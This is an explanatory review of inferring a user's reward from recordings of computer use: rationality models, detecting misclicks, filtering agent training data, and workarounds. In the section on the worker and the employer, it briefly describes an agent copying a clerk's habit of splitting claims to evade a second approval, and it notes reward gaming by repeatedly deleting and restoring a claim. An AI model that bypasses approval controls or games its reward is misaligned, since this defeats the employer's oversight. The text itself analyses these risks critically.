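Software often offers several routes to one result. Suppose the clerk can attach a receipt by icon, menu or dragging, and the learner treats these as three separate options of equal value. Her 97 successes in 100 now imply a gap of ln(97/(3 × 3)) = 2.38, down from 3.48. The gap shrinks by ln 3 = 1.10 because the program offers three ways to attach the receipt.

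### When the model of the person is wrong

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested reward inference from irrational demonstrators in random environments and a simulated car. Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator (β = 10) when the person was irrational in some other way harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did when the learner knew its type. For example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead might take a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator would conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

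In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which mismatches do no harm when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The clerk's misclicks are therefore harmless on both forms, since she hits "Attach receipt" at least 90% of the time. Her splitting of the claim doesn't meet this condition if filing it whole is really the better action. Any mismatch can mislead a learner that assumes perfect choice.

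The result covers only the best policy in the environment where the person worked. To rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, the learner can be wrong only about β, and the error must be the same everywhere. Villin and colleagues explain that a uniform error is harmless because a person twice as consistent as the learner assumed looks like a person with rewards twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change any decision. The two button sizes break this condition because they amount to a different β on each form.

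With few demonstrations, even a uniform error in β matters. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated experts in small grid worlds at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and tested each level as the learner's assumption for each expert. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it. That makes sense for slips, because a learner that assumes near-perfect choices treats every misclick as strong evidence about the reward.

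A small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions are continuous, one can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a hypothetical person whose behaviour is almost identical to the assumed model in every state but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person deviates from the model only at the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice, since a real clerk would have to favour exactly the pixels she happened to click.

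Their more hopeful result needs an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Under that condition,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the person and the model)

Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

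Hong and colleagues first tested this on simulated people. Those in small grid worlds underestimated the role of chance or cared too much about the near future, and others played the game Lunar Lander. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model of the players shifted from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate them, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

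However, the test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to relying on a single best-fitting reward, because most real problems don't have one. They also object to measuring error by comparing parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two rewards rank all policies identically. By this measure, no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees that a small error in observed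 behaviour produces only a small error in the reward.

When a person is nearly indifferent between two options, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse how the inferred reward ranks them. If the person picks option A 50.1% of the time, the inferred reward gap is +0.004, and if they pick it 49.9% of the time, the gap is −0.004. A clerk who succeeds 97 times in 100 is far from this case, at least for that one choice.

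Skalse and Abate's result on discounting is harder to dismiss. Their 2024 paper shows that if the discount factor γ is even slightly wrong, nothing can guarantee that the learned reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one on their scale. Two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct reward.

Demonstrations can't rule out added reward terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the person's discount factor and Φ is a function of the state. These terms cancel out only if the learner uses the same γ. If it uses a slightly different value γ₂, (γ − γ₂)Φ(s′) is left over. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the real reward. The same problem arises if the learner is slightly wrong about what each action leads to.

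Hong and colleagues give a bound for this mistake, in which the divergence between person and model shrinks in proportion to the error in γ. Their result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's because Hong and colleagues rule out the ambiguous additions by assumption, while Skalse and Abate allow all of them. Which result is the better guide depends on how much the learner knows in advance. If the reward for expense claims has a few meaningful features, such as "reimbursed" and "receipt attached", there is little room for a stray Φ, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. There is much more room if the reward is a large neural network that scores screenshots, though neither paper tested office software.

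Skalse and Abate also mention work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on learners that are wrong about which options the person had, an error that can be catastrophic. For example, suppose an expenses system has a bulk-upload function that the clerk has never discovered. A learner that counts it among her options will infer from 100 recordings in which she never uses it that she dislikes it.

### Treating a habit as one choice

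The Boltzmann model predicts a person's next action from the current screen and the reward, so once the reward is known, her past actions don't affect the prediction. Even if the clerk has split 95 claims, the model treats the next as a fresh decision. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has three routes to work and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. If the learner knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

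Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total discounted reward a person can expect from following policy π. In effect, the person picks one policy at random, usually a good one, and sticks to it. Each observed action rules out some policies and makes others more likely, so after four days the model predicts that the person will take the longer route again. The set of all policies is too large to handle directly, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector as input. Each vector produces a different policy, and they train the network to make the policies both rewarding and varied.

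They tested the idea on recordings of people playing three kitchen layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. The standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

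In these tests the reward was already known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of recovering the reward when it isn't. They expect their model to do better at inference too, but left that to future work.

How much it would help with the clerk depends on β. Suppose she splits all 100 large claims, and the learner compares two rewards: under the first, splitting a claim is worth 1 more than filing it whole, and under the second, 1 less. If every claim is a separate choice at β = 1, the recordings favour the first reward by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. If she made a single choice between always splitting and never splitting, and βJ differs by only 1 between the two habits, the factor is e, or about 2.7, which leaves both rewards plausible.

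But J adds up the reward from every claim, so with β still at 1 and no discounting, the two habits differ by 100 in J and the factor is again e¹⁰⁰. To treat the habit as weak evidence, the learner must already assume that people choose their habits much less carefully than their single actions. The recordings alone can't show whether this assumption is true, and Armstrong and Mindermann have proved a more general limit on learning a person's reward and irrationality from the same behaviour.

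## Can misclicks and other slips be recognised and discounted?

A lapse rate lets a learner allow for slips without knowing which actions were slips. Recordings of computer use often make it possible to judge whether a particular action was a slip, because they include what the person did next. If the clerk clicks "Delete claim", presses Ctrl+Z a second later and then clicks "Attach receipt", she almost certainly never wanted to delete the claim.

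### The traces of a slip

The clearest trace is a quick reversal, such as undo, Backspace or the browser's Back button.

Another sign of a slip is a nearby target that makes more sense. A badly aimed click tends to land just past the edge of the intended button, and the next click often lands on that button. If the recorder has stored the accessibility tree, a program can look up which controls lie beside the click. This check doesn't help with a description error, because the person may well click the middle of the wrong button.

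A slip may also change nothing useful on the screen, as when a click lands on blank space or opens a menu that the person immediately closes. But some deliberate actions, such as saving a file, can also leave the screen almost unchanged.

Some slips leave none of these traces. If the clerk types 41.50 instead of 14.50 and doesn't notice, the recording contains an ordinary number in the right field, and only the receipt could reveal the mistake.

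### What people mean when they press undo

In *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, Akers, Simpson and colleagues (2009) tested how reliably reversals indicate usability problems. They gave 35 people 15 minutes to build a bridge or a furnished room in Google SketchUp, a 3D modelling program. The software logged every undo and erase, and participants could also press a button to report a problem. Afterwards they watched 20-second clips of these moments and explained to another participant what had happened.

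The researchers found no usability problem in 64 of the 324 clear clips. Of these false alarms, 63 came from the eraser, which people also used to tidy stray edges and remove temporary guide lines. The other came from an accidental press of the report button, and none came from undo. Undo and erase together revealed 74 of the study's 95 distinct problems, including 23 of the 25 severe ones.

Usability problems include more than slips, however. One participant dragged the edge of a rectangle, expecting the shape to stay rectangular, and undid the change when it became distorted. He made the movement he intended but had misunderstood the tool. An undo therefore suggests that the user did not want the result, but it does not show why.

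The researchers counted a problem as detected if just one clip from one participant revealed it, so the figure of 23 out of 25 also doesn't mean that people undo 92% of their serious mistakes. They deliberately made the tasks precise, because people who choose their own goals may undo something after changing their minds.

*Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* (Akers, Jeffries and colleagues, 2012) repeated the test with 24 people editing photographs in Adobe Photoshop. Of 102 clear clips around an undo, only five were false alarms. In two, the participant was trying out a feature to learn what it did. In another, the participant cleared a selection to see the picture better, then used undo to restore the selection.

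One of the five was a real slip, made by a participant who was hurrying after the experimenters had called time. It was a false alarm for researchers looking for faults in the software, but detecting it would help a reward learner.

Akers and Jeffries's team also compared the undo-based method with conventional usability testing, in which a moderator watches people think aloud. The method revealed none of the three problems with forming a strategy that the conventional tests found, and it was worse at revealing trouble finding features. People with such problems tend to wander through menus or pause, which leaves nothing to undo. The researchers recommend the method only for programs in which people create things, because in a web search, going back can be a normal part of making sense of information.

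### The odds that a click was a slip

Bayes' rule combines this kind of evidence with the learner's prior probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that when the clerk goes to click one of the two buttons, she means to attach a receipt 98% of the time and to delete the claim 2% of the time. She clicks the wrong button 3% of the time. She undoes 80% of her accidental deletions and 2% of her intended ones.

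The recording contains a click on "Delete claim". Before looking at what follows, the learner compares the two ways it could have come about:

slip : intended = (0.98 × 0.03) : (0.02 × 0.97) = 0.0294 : 0.0194 ≈ 1.5 : 1

Although slips are rare, a slip is slightly more likely because the clerk so seldom wants to delete a claim. If she then presses undo, that multiplies the odds of a slip by 0.80/0.02 = 40, to about 61 to 1. If she doesn't, that multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, and they fall to about 0.3 to 1.

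Over 10,000 such occasions, the clicks on "Delete claim" would divide up as follows.

| Her intention | She undoes it | She leaves it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attach a receipt (slip) | 235 | 59 | 294 |
| Delete the claim | 4 | 190 | 194 |

Discarding the clicks she undoes removes 235 slips but also four intended deletions. The other 249 clicks are much harder to deal with, because keeping them all leaves 59 slips in the data and discarding them all loses 190 intended deletions. A learner can instead give each of these clicks a weight of 0.76, the probability that she intended it. The weights add up to the correct total of 190 deletions, but they don't show which clicks were intended.

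If the clerk is exploring a new system and undoes 20% of her intended deletions, an undo raises the odds of a slip only to about 6 to 1. If she is instead clearing out old drafts and means to delete a claim 20% of the time, the odds after an undo are about 5 to 1. Neither Akers study measured how often people undo their slips, so the 80% has no empirical basis.

The starting figure of 98% is a deeper difficulty because it describes what the clerk wants, which is what the learner is trying to find out. The task instruction or other people's recordings can supply a first guess, and the learner can then alternate between estimating which clicks were slips and estimating what she wants. But if the first guess is too confident, the learner may fail to correct it. If the starting probability that she means to attach a receipt is 99.9%, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of a slip even for a deletion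 she leaves in place. The learner would then discount most of the evidence that she sometimes wants to delete claims.

The exact position of a click can help show whether a deletion she doesn't undo was a slip. Suppose the two buttons are 64 pixels wide and touch each other, and 4% of her clicks fall outside the button she aims at. If bad aim is the only possible kind of slip, the odds are about 17 to 1 that a click four pixels inside "Delete claim", on the side nearest "Attach receipt", was a slip. The odds are about 100 to 1 that a click in the middle of "Delete claim" was intended. But a click in the middle could still be a mistake if she confused the two buttons, because she would then have aimed at the middle of the wrong one.

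### Deleting slips or discounting them

Advertising networks have a similar problem. People tap an advertisement by mistake and leave the advertiser's page at once, but the advertiser still pays for the visit. In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) identified such clicks at Yahoo from the time people spent on the page. They assumed the times came from a mixture of up to three overlapping distributions, for accidental clicks, short visits by disappointed users and long visits by interested ones. They used the parameters of the first distribution to set a cut-off for accidental clicks. For one advertisement, the accidental group centred on about 1.8 seconds.

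The researchers had no correct labels to check this against and considered them impossible to obtain. Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, report an indirect check from the same advertising business under a later owner. They treated a return within three seconds as a sign of an accidental click, and 4.17% of all clicks met this criterion. They compared two campaigns shown in the same position on the same site. One attracted 45.5% more clicks overall, but only 6.1% more clicks with a quick return. This is roughly what one would expect if quick returns were mostly accidents, since an advertisement's appeal shouldn't affect how often people click it by mistake.

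The two papers give different impressions of what happens when a company removes these clicks from its training data. Tolomei and colleagues report that a model trained without them raised the click-through rate by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. Kaplan and colleagues write that the company didn't adopt the change, because in live tests the model predicted too few clicks and so won fewer auctions for advertising space. Advertisers pay for accidental clicks too, so a forecast of income has to include them.

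Kaplan and colleagues stopped treating accidental clicks as signs of interest. They instead spread the weight of those clicks over all the occasions when people saw an advertisement without deliberately clicking it, giving more weight to occasions where a separate model predicted a higher chance of an accidental click. In a live test, this earned 1.18% more revenue than the existing system, which made no allowance for accidents.

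A reward learner doesn't need to add the slips back in this way, because it estimates what the clerk wants rather than forecasting her clicks. But deleting slips can bias its estimate too, if the method detects them more easily on some buttons than on others. Suppose "Submit" is next to "Save draft" and the expenses system doesn't let her withdraw a submitted claim. A filter based on undo would remove most accidental deletions and none of the accidental submissions. The learner could then infer that she likes to submit unfinished claims. To avoid this, it needs data on which actions she could have reversed, because leaving an action in place is no evidence that she meant it if she couldn't undo it.

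### Leaving bad steps out of the training targets

Developers of computer-use agents have mostly used language models to judge recorded actions, without an explicit probability calculation. In step-level filtering, a model examines each recorded action separately, and training leaves out the ones it judges to be wrong. For imitation learning, this adds one factor to the usual formula:

−Σₜ mₜ log π(aₜ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ)

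Here mₜ is 1 for an action the agent should learn and 0 for one it should not. The accidental click on "Delete claim" has an mₜ of 0, so training no longer raises its probability. The undo has an mₜ of 1. The click can remain in the policy's input history, so the agent learns to press undo when someone has just deleted a claim by mistake.

Wang and colleagues applied this approach to the errors they had let annotators leave in AgentNet. A model they call the reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action and checks the action itself. If the step is wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why, and training ignores the step. If the step is correct, the reflector describes what the step changed.

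Another model, the generator, then writes the reasoning that the agent will learn to produce before each action. It receives the reflector's earlier comments, the task, the history and the screenshots, with a red marker and an enlarged image showing where the person clicked. When the clerk undoes her mistake, the generator might write that the last click deleted the claim and the next step is to restore it. The agent therefore learns to explain the slip as well as repair it. The person in the recording never wrote this reasoning, so it is a reconstruction of what she might have thought.

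Wang and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a real desktop and a program checks the result. They trained one model on about 17,000 recordings with a simpler style of reasoning from an earlier project, and another with the new reflective reasoning. The second model succeeded on 15.3% of tasks, compared with 11.5% for the first. They conjecture that the second model was better at correcting itself.

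However, the comparison changes the whole style of reasoning, including its planning, its memory of earlier steps and its length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing bad steps. In another of their experiments, training on reasoning at three levels of detail instead of one raised the success rate from 13.1% to 18.5%, so the form of the reasoning can change the success rate by more than the 3.8 points in question. The success rate also varies by chance. It ranged from 23.1% to 26.2% across three runs of a different finished model from the same project.

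In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the filter itself, though on recordings of AI agents rather than people. They took successful runs that human annotators had checked, stopped each one at several points, and had an agent carry out a new task from there. A language model then checked whether each later step was reasonable at that point in the task and matched the change on the screen. Training left out any step that failed either check but kept any later correction.

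Several tasks shared the steps before the branching point, so they needed a different check for those steps. Opening a file called report.pdf makes sense if the task is to email the report, but might be irrelevant to another task that starts from the same screen. The model therefore generated ten combinations of action and reason for each step in each task. If none of them fitted the change on the screen, they left the step out of training for that task only. A filter has to take the goal into account because the same click can be useful in one task and noise in another.

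Wei and colleagues trained three models with and without these checks. The success rates on OSWorld were 20.56% with the checks and 19.15% without them for the first model, 7.94% and 7.01% for the second, and 7.01% and 6.54% for the third. The percentages correspond to a test set of 214 tasks, so the three models completed three, two and one more tasks with the checks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The version without the checks also used a simpler way of writing the reasoning, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing bad steps either.

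Another part of their procedure would be a mistake if applied to a recording of a person. When the agent drifted from its task, for example by choosing font size 19 instead of 20, a model could rewrite the task to match what the agent had done. This is reasonable for producing training data, which only requires that the instruction and the actions agree. But applied to the clerk's recording, it could change "file the claim for the Brussels trip" to "delete the claim for the Brussels trip", and the learner would treat her slip as her goal.

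The filters also make mistakes. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, used one model to judge whether each step fitted a sensible plan and another to judge whether the agent had carried it out correctly. The models agreed with human annotators 88.7% and 90.6% of the time, respectively. Because slips are rare, most of the steps that such a filter rejects could still be good ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recorded steps are slips, and a filter judges both slips and good steps correctly 90.6% of the time. It would catch about 36 slips but also reject about 90 good steps, so roughly seven in ten of its rejections would be wrong.

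Losing 90 good steps at random would do little harm in a large dataset. But Wang and colleagues' reflector leaves out redundant steps as well as incorrect ones, so it might systematically remove a screen-reader user's repeated Tab presses.

A filter that compares only the screens immediately before and after an action also misses the delayed errors that are common among agents. Bu and colleagues found that most errors in AgentNet and two other training datasets could be recognised immediately. To measure how well agents recover from errors that agents make, they replayed failed runs up to or beyond the decisive error and then let a different agent take over. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on AgentNet's slips and repairs, recognised the error in 46.3% of cases. It completed 40.7% of the tasks when it took over directly after the error, but 19.0% when it took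 over five steps later. Training on human slips that are quickly repaired may prepare agents poorly for errors that take longer to appear.

### Corrections as evidence about the reward

Filtering removes slips, but the corrections that follow them contain information about what the user prefers. When the clerk undoes the deletion, she indicates that she prefers having the claim to continuing without it. This comparison between two states holds even if she deleted the claim on purpose and then changed her mind.

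The Boltzmann model can express how strong this evidence is. If she restores the claim after 80% of her accidental deletions, and β is 1, the inferred difference in value between undoing and carrying on is

Q(undo) − Q(carry on) = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

This estimate is probably too low, because she can't choose to undo a deletion she hasn't noticed. If she failed to notice half of the slips she left in place, she undid 80 of every 90 she noticed, and the difference becomes ln(80/10) = 2.08. As with the undiscovered bulk-upload function, the learner needs information about which options she was aware of.

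The effort she puts into the repair adds to the evidence. Pressing Ctrl+Z shows only that the restored claim is worth more to her than one keystroke. If undo isn't available and she spends four minutes re-entering the claim, she presumably considers it worth at least that much work.

The learner could represent this preference as a reward for restoring a claim or as a penalty for every moment the claim is missing. Either would explain why the clerk pressed undo, but only the penalty matches what she presumably cares about. With the reward, an agent could gain by repeatedly deleting and restoring the same claim. With the penalty, it could only lose reward by doing so.

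Undoing a mistake can also undo good work. Suppose a user makes a mistake, completes two useful steps and then notices. If the program undoes the most recent action first, she has to press undo three times and repeat the two useful steps. A learner that treated all three reversed actions as unwanted would be wrong about two of them, but it could correct this by checking which ones she repeats. The Photoshop user who cleared a selection and then restored it wanted both states, one after the other, so his undo didn't mean that clearing the selection was a mistake.

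People also correct only the results they notice and regret, so the clerk does not undo the charge to the closed project code or the split claims.

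## Is a habitual workaround an error, a preference or a response to a bad system?

Besides splitting claims, the clerk drafts each claim in a spreadsheet and then copies the entries into the expenses form, because the form once timed out and lost half an hour of her work. The time-out happened months before anyone recorded her, so the recording contains only a slow method that she uses every time and never corrects.

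### How nurses get round a barcode scanner

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that each patient gets the right medicine. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the system raises an alert if they don't match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff at five US hospitals got round these checks. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of logs from four of the hospitals.

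They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another, nurses recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff changed a step or added one. For example, some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead.

The researchers also identified 31 probable causes, including chewed wristbands, dead batteries, sleeping patients and carts too big for the room. Some barcodes were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. The system also timed out if a nurse took too long to confirm that the patient had received the medicine, a cause similar to the clerk's.

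A single workaround could have many causes. Koppel and colleagues linked giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes, so the missing scan alone doesn't show whether the barcode was torn, the scanner was broken or the nurse was in a hurry. In the review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, the reviewers also had to look up the suggested cause of some behaviours in published studies before they could decide whether those behaviours were workarounds.

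According to the logs, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. The system made them give a reason, but in more than three quarters of the medicine overrides they reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, not why. Koppel and colleagues point out that these rates don't measure how common workarounds are. The rates include overrides that a nurse may have had to make because a barcode was torn, and they miss workarounds such as scanning a copy of the barcode kept on the doorjamb, which leaves what looks like a normal record.

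Koppel and colleagues considered none of the workarounds malicious and traced many to the design of the system. But the checks were also valuable, because 23,828 alerts at four of the hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were about to do over one year. The observations date from 2003 to 2006, but a later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work among the problems that undermine these systems.

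### From an obstacle to a habit

Alter's *Theory of Workarounds* (2014) defines a workaround as a change people make to an existing way of working to get past something they believe is keeping them from an organisational or personal goal. The obstacle can be a fault, a missing resource, an established practice or a manager's expectation. The definition excludes accidents and mistakes, so a slip does not count as a workaround. Unlike Reason's violations, a workaround need not break a rule.

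In the theory, an obstacle and the person's goals together create a perceived need for a workaround. The person thinks of possible workarounds, which depends on what they know about the system. They weigh the benefits, costs and risks of each, including the chance that someone will notice and whether it would be right. They then carry out one or none of them. The consequences can fall on them or on other people. A recording of the clerk contains only the execution and perhaps some of the consequences, so an IRL algorithm has to infer the rest.

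Alter built the theory from examples in about 300 articles and notes that a stronger test would use new cases. Alter found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then rejected. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) add that studies have used the word "workaround" for different phenomena, which puts some of the theoretical conclusions in doubt.

People sometimes keep using a workaround after it has served its original purpose, so their reason for continuing it may differ from their reason for starting it. In one factory that Alter describes, engineers had trouble integrating a new grinding machine, so they installed a temporary manual workaround. The operators came to depend on it and stopped the engineers from removing it, and the factory never made full use of the new machine as a result.

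### Why people keep slow methods

In 1987, John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described the "paradox of the active user": people are too busy using their software to learn more about it, even though learning would often save them time in the long run. They gave two reasons. People want results now, so they put off learning anything that doesn't help with the task at hand. People also interpret new software in terms of what they already know, and can miss what is different about it.

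Experience doesn't reliably lead people to efficient methods. *Resolving the Paradox of the Active User* (Fu and Gray, 2004) describes people who kept using inefficient methods although better ones were available. According to *The Acquisition and Asymmetric Transfer of Interactive Routines* (Gray and Veksler, 2005), some of them had practised with one system for 20 or 40 hours, and others had used another for two years. Fu and Gray found that the favoured methods were familiar and worked in many situations. Each step also changed something on the screen at once, which prompted the next step. People were choosing whatever was easiest at each moment, even though the resulting method was slow overall.

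The clerk's spreadsheet fits this description. She uses it for other work too, and the total updates as soon as she types a figure.

Suppose the expenses system also has an import template that takes 20 minutes to learn and saves two minutes per claim. Over 100 claims, learning it would save her a net 180 minutes. If a reward learner assumes that she knows about the template and that she considers all the later consequences, it might infer that she values using the spreadsheet at more than 180 minutes of work. But if she considers only the next few minutes, her habit isn't evidence of such a strong preference.

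### Three readings of the same clicks

At least three explanations fit each of the clerk's habits, and they call for different conclusions about her reward.

| Explanation | Drafting in a spreadsheet | Splitting large claims | What the learner should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never learned the better route | She doesn't know that the form now saves drafts | A colleague taught her to enter large claims in parts, and she thinks the form rejects them whole | The habit doesn't show that she prefers it to the better route |
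| The official route has a cost that the recording doesn't show | The form still times out when a phone call interrupts her | The second approval takes three weeks, and she has to pay her card bill in two | She wants to avoid the delay or the lost work, and the habit is only a means |
| She wants to avoid a rule | The form logs every change, and she doesn't want auditors to see her earlier figures | She doesn't want a second approver to look at the claim | She does prefer the habit, but an agent may have no right to copy it |

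If the user never learned the better route, an agent should use it and perhaps tell her about it. If the form still times out, the agent's reward needs to penalise lost entries. An agent that can fill in the form in 20 seconds may then have no reason to use the spreadsheet.

The problem with the form is especially hard to detect because a successful workaround removes the evidence of it. As long as the clerk drafts elsewhere, the form never times out while she is typing, so someone watching 100 recordings could conclude that it works perfectly. Auditors are a less likely explanation for the spreadsheet than for the split claims, but the clicks would be the same whether or not auditors were the reason.

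### When the worker and the employer disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the aims of the person who did the work. If large expense claims need a second approval that takes three weeks, a clerk who wants her money sooner serves her aim by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. An agent that inferred her reward perfectly would therefore split claims too. Her employer wants someone to check large claims, though it presumably also wants to repay staff on time.

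Alter lists balancing personal, local and organisational interests among the dilemmas that workarounds create, but the theory does not cover the boundary between questionable and illegitimate workarounds. The examples show why that boundary is hard to draw. They range from competent work, such as an accountant advising a client to split one large contract into two to take advantage of favourable accounting rules, to lying, such as a technician recording his own error as the customer's.

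An employer's rules don't fully describe what it wants. One hotel chain restricted its staff's internet connection so tightly that a marketing manager paid for a private network to use from home, with the tacit support of the hotel's general manager. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) examines cases in two organisations where managers could either tolerate a workaround or prohibit it.

One reasonable approach is to ask who bears the consequences. The spreadsheet mainly takes up the clerk's own time, so an agent working for her can follow her preference. The second approval protects the employer's money, and neither she nor an agent acting for her has the authority to waive it, whatever reward the agent has learned. Copying her habit of avoiding it might also teach the agent to get round other restrictions. The agent can still help her get repaid quickly by filing the whole claim promptly,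 reminding the approver and reporting that approvals take three weeks.

Even this approach needs exceptions. A nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without scanning it breaks the protocol, but the hospital would presumably want her to.

### Options the person never had

The undiscovered bulk-upload function was an example of what *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) calls choice-set misspecification, where the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper chooses an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A learner that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

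In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option depends on its reward relative to the rewards of the other options in the choice set. If the set contains only one option, that option's probability is 1 under every reward function, so the choice provides no information about what the person wants.

A wrong choice set can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the form times out so often that the clerk can't type into it directly. She can draft the claim in a spreadsheet, which takes 10 minutes, or fill in a paper form, which takes 15, and she chooses the spreadsheet. The learner's choice set omits the paper form and wrongly includes typing into the form, at 5 minutes, and using the import template, at 3. The learner compares two possible rewards, one that subtracts 0.5 for every minute of work and one that adds 0.5, with β = 1 and equal prior probabilities.

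| Options in the assumed choice set | Conclusion from one choice of the spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| 10 and 15 minutes (her real options) | 12 to 1 that she dislikes spending time |
| 3, 5 and 10 minutes | 42 to 1 that she likes spending time |
| 3, 5, 10 and 15 minutes | 3.5 to 1 that she likes spending time |

She took the fastest route she had, but with the wrong choice set it looks like the slowest.

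Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes with simulated people who chose routes through small grids containing a goal and patches of lava. They measured regret, the true reward the learner lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. When both sets included the best route, average regret was between −0.04 and 0.04. When the person couldn't take the best route but the learner assumed they could, average regret was 0.228 if the learner's set also included all the person's real options. If the learner's set left out some of those options, average regret rose to 2.059, with a worst case of 24.7. The median was zero in every condition, so a few very bad cases account for the high average.

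They suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. In the clerk's example, adding the paper form to the assumed options cuts the odds in favor of the wrong conclusion from 42:1 to 3.5:1. But office software has many functions that a given user has never heard of, and adding those makes the inference worse. One more unknown three-minute function would raise the odds from 3.5:1 to 6:1.

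A learner can instead treat the person's knowledge as uncertain. Suppose the form now works, and the learner is comparing a reward under which drafting in the spreadsheet is worth 1 more than direct entry with one under which it is worth 1 less. If the learner treats it as certain that the clerk knows she can type into the form, ten spreadsheet drafts in a row favour the first reward by about 22,000 to 1. If it starts with a 50% probability that she knows, the drafts favour the first reward by only 1.04 to 1, and the probability that she knows falls to about 2%. A single recording in which she types straight into the form would show that she knew about that option at least once.

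### Finding workarounds in event logs

Many business systems keep an event log, which records each step in a case, such as a patient's stay or an expense claim, with its time and often the person responsible. Process mining researchers use these logs to reconstruct how work is really done. Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024) write in *Forging the LongSWORD* that such methods detect deviations easily but that distinguishing workarounds from related behaviour is hard.

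Their work builds on a framework called SWORD, which searches a log for 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. The patterns concern the order of the steps, the data people enter, who does each step and how long it takes. For example, a step may be missing, a value may be unusual, or someone may enter a whole day's measurements at once. Thirteen of the patterns require no prior knowledge of the process, so they can reveal workarounds that nobody has described. The others need a specific rule, such as a requirement to record two pain scores before a patient leaves the emergency department. Analysts then show the most suspicious cases to people who know the work and ask whether they are workarounds. In two hospital departments, this procedure uncovered 11 types of workaround.

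In the expenses log, a claim the clerk has split might appear as two claims for the same trip, filed minutes apart and each just under 500 euros. An analyst would still have to ask her about them, because one trip can produce separate hotel and railway bills. If everyone in her department splits claims, a search for unusual cases might miss hers, but a search based on the approval rule could find them.

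That log wouldn't include the spreadsheet, because she uses it outside the expenses system. At most, it would show that she fills in a long form suspiciously fast. A screen recording would include the spreadsheet, but neither record would contain her reason, so someone would still have to ask her.

### Removing the obstacle

A more direct test is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the habit persists. If the clerk types in her spreadsheet because she fears the form will time out, she should start typing into the form once it reliably saves drafts and she knows that it does. If she keeps using the spreadsheet, the time-out can't be the whole explanation.

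The split claims need more care, because the obvious change doesn't separate all three explanations.

| Change | She thinks the form rejects large claims | The second approval is too slow | She wants to avoid the second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show her that the form accepts large claims | Stops splitting | Continues | Continues |
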